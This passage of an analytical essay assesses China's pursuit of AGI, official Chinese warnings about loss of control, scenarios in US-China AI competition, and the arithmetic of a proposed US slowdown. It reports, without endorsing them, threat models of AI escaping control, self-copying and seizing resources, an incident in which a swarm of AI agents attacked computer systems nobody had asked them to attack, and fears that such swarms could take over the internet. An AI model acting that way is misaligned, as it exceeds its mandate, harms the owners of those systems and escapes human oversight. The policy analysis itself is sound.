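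The ambiguity affects one of the most important official statements. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier. The sentence is too short to show whether the Politburo was endorsing AGI or just wanted China to have good chatbots.

The five-year plan of March 2026 is easier to interpret. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a passage in which the government encourages work on agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and wants researchers to "explore pathways" towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next sentence is about general-purpose large models, which also have *tongyong* in their name. The government probably meant AGI in the first sentence, since those models get their own sentence and already exist, so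 researchers wouldn't need to explore pathways to them. But the instruction to explore is modest and comes with no target or budget.

Xi Jinping's best-known remarks on AI are about self-reliance and access rather than AGI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for a nationwide effort to achieve self-reliance, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A leader could have these concerns whether or not he expects AGI.

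Beijing has also avoided adopting American terms. When President Trump began saying "super intelligence" instead of AI in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

### The case that Beijing is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is between American companies. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a priority, and there was no sign of a huge state project like the Manhattan Project. The government was instead helping companies of all sizes get computing power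 and data, and pushing them to adopt AI.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a similar difference in outlook. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a very wide range of industries, which is the idea behind AI Plus. In Sheehan's view, Americans tend to treat each new result as a clue to whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the same results without AGI in mind. Even so, he thinks AI is now by far the technology they care about most.

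The idea has supporters among Chinese scholars who talk to officials. One is Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets people from the planning agency and several ministries. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares American AI to a Daoist seeking immortality through sudden enlightenment, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who gets better at one trade after another. He suspects AI may get ever closer to the "singularity", the point at which machines outgrow human abilities, without reaching it. But he names DeepSeek as a Chinese company that is following the Americans towards general AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS, who introduces the English translation, agrees that China's leaders seem to have preferred practical uses so far. She adds that Xi's belief in AI as a cure for all of the country's problems is "no less messianic" than the American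 pursuit of superintelligence.

The strongest part of this case is that Beijing has set no target date for AGI. It sets numerical goals for robots, phones and AI agents, so it would be odd to leave out AGI if that were its top priority. A secret programme is possible, but it would need many advanced chips, and Chinese labs already complain that they can't get enough. Advisers' doubts are weaker evidence because they can change quickly. The Wire China's article also came out before the five-year plan and most of the AI results of 2026, which have changed minds elsewhere.

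### The case that Beijing is taking a different route

Researchers at CSET have argued for years that China is pursuing AGI by several routes and that Americans miss this because they look only at language models. One route is brain-inspired AI, which borrows from the way brains work. The State Council listed it among its research priorities in 2017. Another is embodied AI, in which a robot or other machine learns by acting in the physical world.

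CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* applies the argument to one city. Developers there hope to feed AI data from all human activity, such as industry and public services, instead of relying on unreliable text from the web. Each use would supply data that improves the system, making it more useful, and they expect AGI to emerge from this cycle. If they are right, AI Plus could be a step towards AGI, even though it looks like an alternative.

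In the essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese scientists more widely are converging on the same idea, that intelligence needs interaction with the physical world, while Silicon Valley expects a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software. Qian suspects that each country imagines the kind of AGI it is best equipped to build. China has factories and robot suppliers but few chips, while the United States has chips but few factories and robot suppliers.

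CSET's evidence shows that some Chinese developers and officials hope to reach AGI this way, but it doesn't show how much the central government is counting on it. The State Council's lists of research priorities are long, and including an item commits the government to little. A local developer who wants state support also has a reason to present a traffic or factory system as a step towards AGI.

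The labs with the best models mostly disagree with the embodied route. Liang puts robots last in his sequence of steps and says world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. Tang stresses self-improvement, which Tencent's Yao Shunyu calls "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. If China reaches AGI in the next few years, it will probably follow a route much like the American one. The embodied route could matter more if progress in language models stalls.

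### What would tell the two readings apart

China's government would put AI into factories whether it wanted only useful applications or hoped to reach AGI that way, so wider adoption doesn't show which goal it has. Data sharing might be more informative. If the Wuhan projects are meant to produce general intelligence, what one system learns in a hospital or a steelworks should feed into a shared model that gets better at unrelated tasks. At present, Chinese organisations tend to keep their data to themselves.

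How China uses its scarce chips would be more informative. The five-year plan includes only feasibility studies for giant computing clusters. If the government built one and devoted most of its capacity to a single general model, that would be strong evidence of an attempt to reach AGI, especially if adoption projects had to wait for chips. So far Beijing has done nearly the opposite by restricting purchases from Nvidia to help Chinese suppliers. That policy makes sense if China's leaders are planning over ten or twenty years, but very little sense if they expect AGI in three years and think coming second would be a disaster.

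A government that saw its best models as a decisive strategic asset would probably not let companies release them openly. Chinese lab leaders said in July 2026 that they had felt no official pressure to stop doing so, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), but there were also public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Such restrictions would suggest that Beijing had come to see the models as a decisive asset, though fear of cyberattacks could also explain them.

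On current evidence, Beijing wants China to be able to build AGI but is not racing to do so. Supporters of these two readings disagree less than they suggest, because one reading is mainly about the eventual goal and the other about urgency.

### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since at least 2021, when a science ministry ethics document called for AI to remain under human control at all times. For several years this was a minor theme compared with censorship and economic growth. In July 2024 the Party's leadership promised a system to supervise AI safety and mentioned it alongside public safety problems such as pandemics. But the official explanation of the decision referred to jobs, privacy and international norms, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren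 and Guest, 2025).

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. The association is a network of existing universities and research centres, with contact details at Tsinghua University. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do.

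Some of the people behind China's AI work are worried about it. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He also researches brain-inspired AI, so his fear of advanced AI has not stopped him from working towards it.

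The government's motives are less clear. Singer and colleagues think it backed the association mainly to have a voice in international discussions. They also see signs in one of Xi's speeches that the association may be influencing the leadership. At the April 2025 study session, Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. In a commentary on that remark for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Zhang Xin listed bias, privacy, deepfakes, lost jobs and, last, loss of control.

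Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, was more specific. It made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles, and said that future AI might gain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control. The national cybersecurity standards committee and its partners published the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It does not bind companies, but Chinese regulators often develop such documents into standards.

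On 16 November 2026, an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Translation is a problem here too, because some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

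Sheehan is judging the outlet, and that doesn't make the essay policy. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view. It doesn't call for slowing down, and it appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when Beijing had a diplomatic reason to look responsible. Later that month, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, in the state-run Global Times, mocked an American forecast that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. It called the Chinese debate "clear-eyed" and praised AI Plus.

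Officials also seem to worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (September 2026) described social disorder as Beijing's more immediate fear. This is consistent with China's current rules, which are strictest about what models tell the public.

The warnings are still evidence that belief in AGI is growing. People who think AI will only ever be a tool have no reason to fear an intelligence explosion, and a Party journal is unlikely to have printed such a warning in 2018. The warnings are weaker evidence of caution, since Beijing has so far put few limits on how powerful a model companies may train. The companies may be less worried than some of the officials. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which may lead them to see the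 dangers as manageable.

If China's leaders came to expect AGI soon, they could tighten their control over the labs, give them far more chips, or both. In a December 2025 interview that Qian quotes, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that China did not strike him as "that AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and worth almost any effort. This relieved him because he feared that a country that reached this conclusion late would have to do more to catch up and might take dangerous risks.

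## How could China reach transformative AI first?

To reach transformative AI first, a Chinese lab has to pass American labs, because it would still come second if it followed them by a few months or less. That could happen if China gains something it now lacks, such as enough chips or a much better method, or if American labs slow down or get stuck.

### Two scenarios in which China stays second

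*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month story about how AI might surpass its makers. In it, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best lab is about six months behind. The Chinese government then pools the labs' research and sends most new chips to one giant site. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model that is already speeding up AI research. Even so, the Chinese lab is about two months behind that autumn, and China doesn't come first in either of the story's two endings.

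The first two numbers were good guesses. Epoch AI finds that just under 10% of new AI computing power goes to China, and most careful estimates of the lag fall between two and eight months. The pooling hasn't happened, and Chinese labs still compete with one another. The imagined theft is set two months from now. Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear that a race will end with AI escaping human control. A close Chinese rival is essential to their story because it gives American leaders a reason to hurry.

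Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, assumes that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 and describes two scenarios for the competition between the United States and China. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China gets their equivalent in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done little. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China has put them to work faster in its economy and army and sells them cheaply abroad.

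Anthropic warns in its introduction that Chinese companies could overtake America. But in its detailed worst-case scenario, Chinese models are still slightly less capable than American ones, and the concern is mainly that China gains more from its second-best models.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. The US government has since adopted one of them by restricting chip rentals. The restriction makes the first scenario somewhat more likely, though no careful measurement yet shows a 12-month lead.

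### Chinese chips catch up, or Washington sells its own

China could build the most powerful training clusters itself if its chip industry caught up before anyone reached AGI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reports that the Chinese expect catching up to take ten years in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He bases this part of the essay mostly on private conversations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

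If Chinese labs have plenty of good chips by 2035, ten years from 2025, that is too late if AGI arrives around 2030. If it arrives around 2050, they could have 15 years to use them. But the trend over the next year or so is against China. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's output of computing power will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, half of this year's share.

China would reach transformative AI much sooner if the United States sold it the chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the Institute for Progress's projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that ratio to ten, and the sales that the administration was then considering would cut it to about two. If computing power were all that mattered and grew fourfold a year, China would lag by about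 30, 20 and 6 months respectively.

Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but large sales never followed. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips because they were trying to build up their own suppliers. Beijing has therefore given up some of the computing power it could have gained quickly through imports to improve its chances of developing a domestic supply, which will take longer.

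### A method that needs less computing power

A Chinese lab could also find a way to build AGI with far fewer chips. To make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, it would need to cut the required computing power tenfold. Better methods already cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold a year, so a tenfold cut equals about 15 months of ordinary progress. The lab would have to make all of that progress before anyone else and keep it secret.

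The harder part for China would be keeping a discovery secret. OpenAI hid the method behind its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. American labs could probably copy a Chinese discovery about as fast, and would then apply it with many more chips. Anthropic makes the related argument that better algorithms multiply the value of computing power rather than replace it.

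Still, a four-month head start could be enough if the discovery were the last thing missing. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thinks continual learning is the next big step, and nobody knows which lab will solve it. In 2022, 28% of the authors sampled at a leading AI conference worked at Chinese institutions. China would make more than a quarter of breakthroughs if they came in proportion to researchers, and about a tenth if they came in proportion to computing power. Neither share is small enough to rule this route out, but China would also need to make the right breakthrough when it mattered.

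### Stolen weights

A leading model is easy to copy once a thief has access to it. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights in just over three hours.

A Chinese lab that stole the first AGI would make China the second country to have one. To be first, the lab would have to steal an earlier model and improve it faster than its American owner, despite having fewer chips to run it on. If the model could do AI research, an owner with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies of it.

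Theft matters more in combination with something else, such as an American slowdown. Stolen research methods could also be more useful than stolen weights, because a lab can apply them to every later model. Anthropic's list of the ways Chinese labs stay close named smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, but not stolen weights. Astral Codex Ten points out that safety rules may help prevent theft. California's law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and measures that stop an AI system from escaping also make it harder for spies to break in.

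### A long plateau

Progress in AI could also stall for several years, short of AGI, if current methods stop producing gains. If Chinese labs kept their pace until they hit the same limit, a seven-month lag would disappear in seven months. The two countries would then be level, and whoever first found a way past the limit would take the lead. A stall might also frighten the investors who pay for American data centres, which would shrink America's advantage in chips.

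If AI progress plateaus, China's best chance of reaching transformative AI first may be to deploy existing models faster than its rivals, even without leading on AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten, Beijing's actual strategy is to accept models that are one or two years behind and get them into robots, drones and factories sooner. Ding's research gives some reason to doubt that China would be faster outside manufacturing.

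The larger problem is that AI progress shows no sign of a plateau in 2026, when models have set record scores and AI has proved famous theorems. Progress could still stall later, and the stall would probably look sudden.

### Why the leader's advantage may grow

All the slower routes get worse for China if AI speeds up AI research. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic expects the effect to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, the experiments produce better methods, and the resulting models do more of the next round of research.

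Faster research means more progress during a lead of a few months, but it doesn't by itself make the lead longer. If AI tripled the speed of research, a seven-month lead would equal 21 months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese labs got the same speedup when they reached that level, they would still be seven months behind. The lag would grow only if their speedup were smaller, which seems likely given their shortage of chips for running many AI researchers at once.

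Chinese labs get some of the research boost from American models too. Anthropic complains that they use these models as tools for their own research. The boost is also limited because physical experiments and training runs take time, however clever the researchers are. Even so, the boost to American labs is the best reason to think that China's chances in the next few years are poor unless the United States chooses to slow down.

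### The proposal to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He cited the speed of progress and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

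Amodei set out three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments and find ways to check that everyone keeps it.

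Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed a slowdown, but President Trump did not. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters the next day (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he later called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would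 hold back newer rivals. He added that the leading companies could slow down without permission and had a selfish reason to, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to put independent people in charge of any slowdown, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Huang, who dismissed the danger, also had a commercial interest because his company sells chips.

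China's commerce ministry objected to the part of Amodei's essay about China, calling the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead by cutting off China's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the state-run China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China Daily also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

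### How long could the United States slow down?

The basic sum is short. Measure progress in months at the normal pace, and suppose the United States has a seven-month lead. If it drops to half speed and China carries on as before, China gains half a month every month and draws level after 14 months. In general,

months until level = lead ÷ (China's speed − America's speed)

where 1 is the normal speed. A complete stop would use up the lead in seven months, and three-quarters speed would use it up in 28.

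This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which is almost certainly wrong, given how much Chinese labs gain from distillation and from following proven methods. Suppose a share *f* of China's speed rises and falls with America's. If America's speed is *s*, China's becomes 1 − *f*(1 − *s*), and

months until level = lead ÷ ((1 − *f*)(1 − *s*))

With a seven-month lead, China draws level after this many months:

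| Share of China's speed that depends on America's | US at three-quarters speed | US at half speed | US stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| A quarter | 37 | 19 | 9 |
| Half | 56 | 28 | 14 |
| Three-quarters | 112 | 56 | 28 |

If half of China's speed comes from following, the United States can run at half speed for more than two years, instead of 14 months, before China catches up. The table probably still understates the effect, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. A Chinese lab that is almost level has to rely on its own discoveries. If it would advance at less than half the normal pace on those alone, it would never pass an American lab moving at half speed.

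Nobody has measured this share well. The essay *America First* cites a rough attempt by the researcher Gavin Leech, made after a Moonshot release, to separate the sources of such models' progress. The essay concludes that slowing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but describes this as speculation. It also suggests that American labs could delay new releases while continuing to make progress internally. That would preserve their lead by denying followers new models to copy, but would do little about dangers that arise inside the labs.

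The size of the lead matters as much as how much China copies. By Raschka's measure, the lead was about three months in early December. If China copied nothing, the leader could work at half speed for only six months before China caught up, compared with four years if the lead were 24 months.

If Chinese progress is independent of American progress, pacing can delay AGI by at most the length of the US lead before China gets there first. This holds whether the United States slows down a little for a long time or a lot for a short time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on safety. A seven-month lead is too short for that, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants to secure would be enough. This explains why he combines a slowdown with tighter controls on China, and why Beijing has little reason to help.

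Ordinary safety rules would slow the United States much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the testing and reporting rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that would set the United States back about five days.

### Does a short lead decide anything?

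Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. The answer depends on what a country could do with a lead of a few months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei wrote that if China led, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and that an advantage on a test may vanish with the next release. He also thinks Amodei is inconsistent in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing.

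The case for racing usually relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't provide one at the present pace of progress, but the case for racing would be much harder to dismiss if AI were doing most AI research.

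Cyberattacks are the clearest case in which even an ordinary lead matters, because they don't require building factories first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. Such an advantage fades once defenders can use these models too. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

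A large American lead could itself provoke China. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Because Taiwan makes Nvidia's best chips, an attack could slow American labs far more than any pacing agreement, though it would also cut off chips that Chinese labs smuggle or rent.

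### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

If the US and China agreed to slow down together, each could do so without losing ground to the other. In September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but they have agreed on much less.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two sides set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), gives the same two results. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*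 (2026), Trump said of AI before the summit that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi spoke instead of keeping AI under human control.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. If it does, that could help with pacing later, because each side would need a way to judge the other's models.

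Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on chip rentals. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

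None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition, and that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. For now, an American slowdown would have to come from the companies or from a change of policy in Washington, and its length would depend on how far ahead American labs were. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
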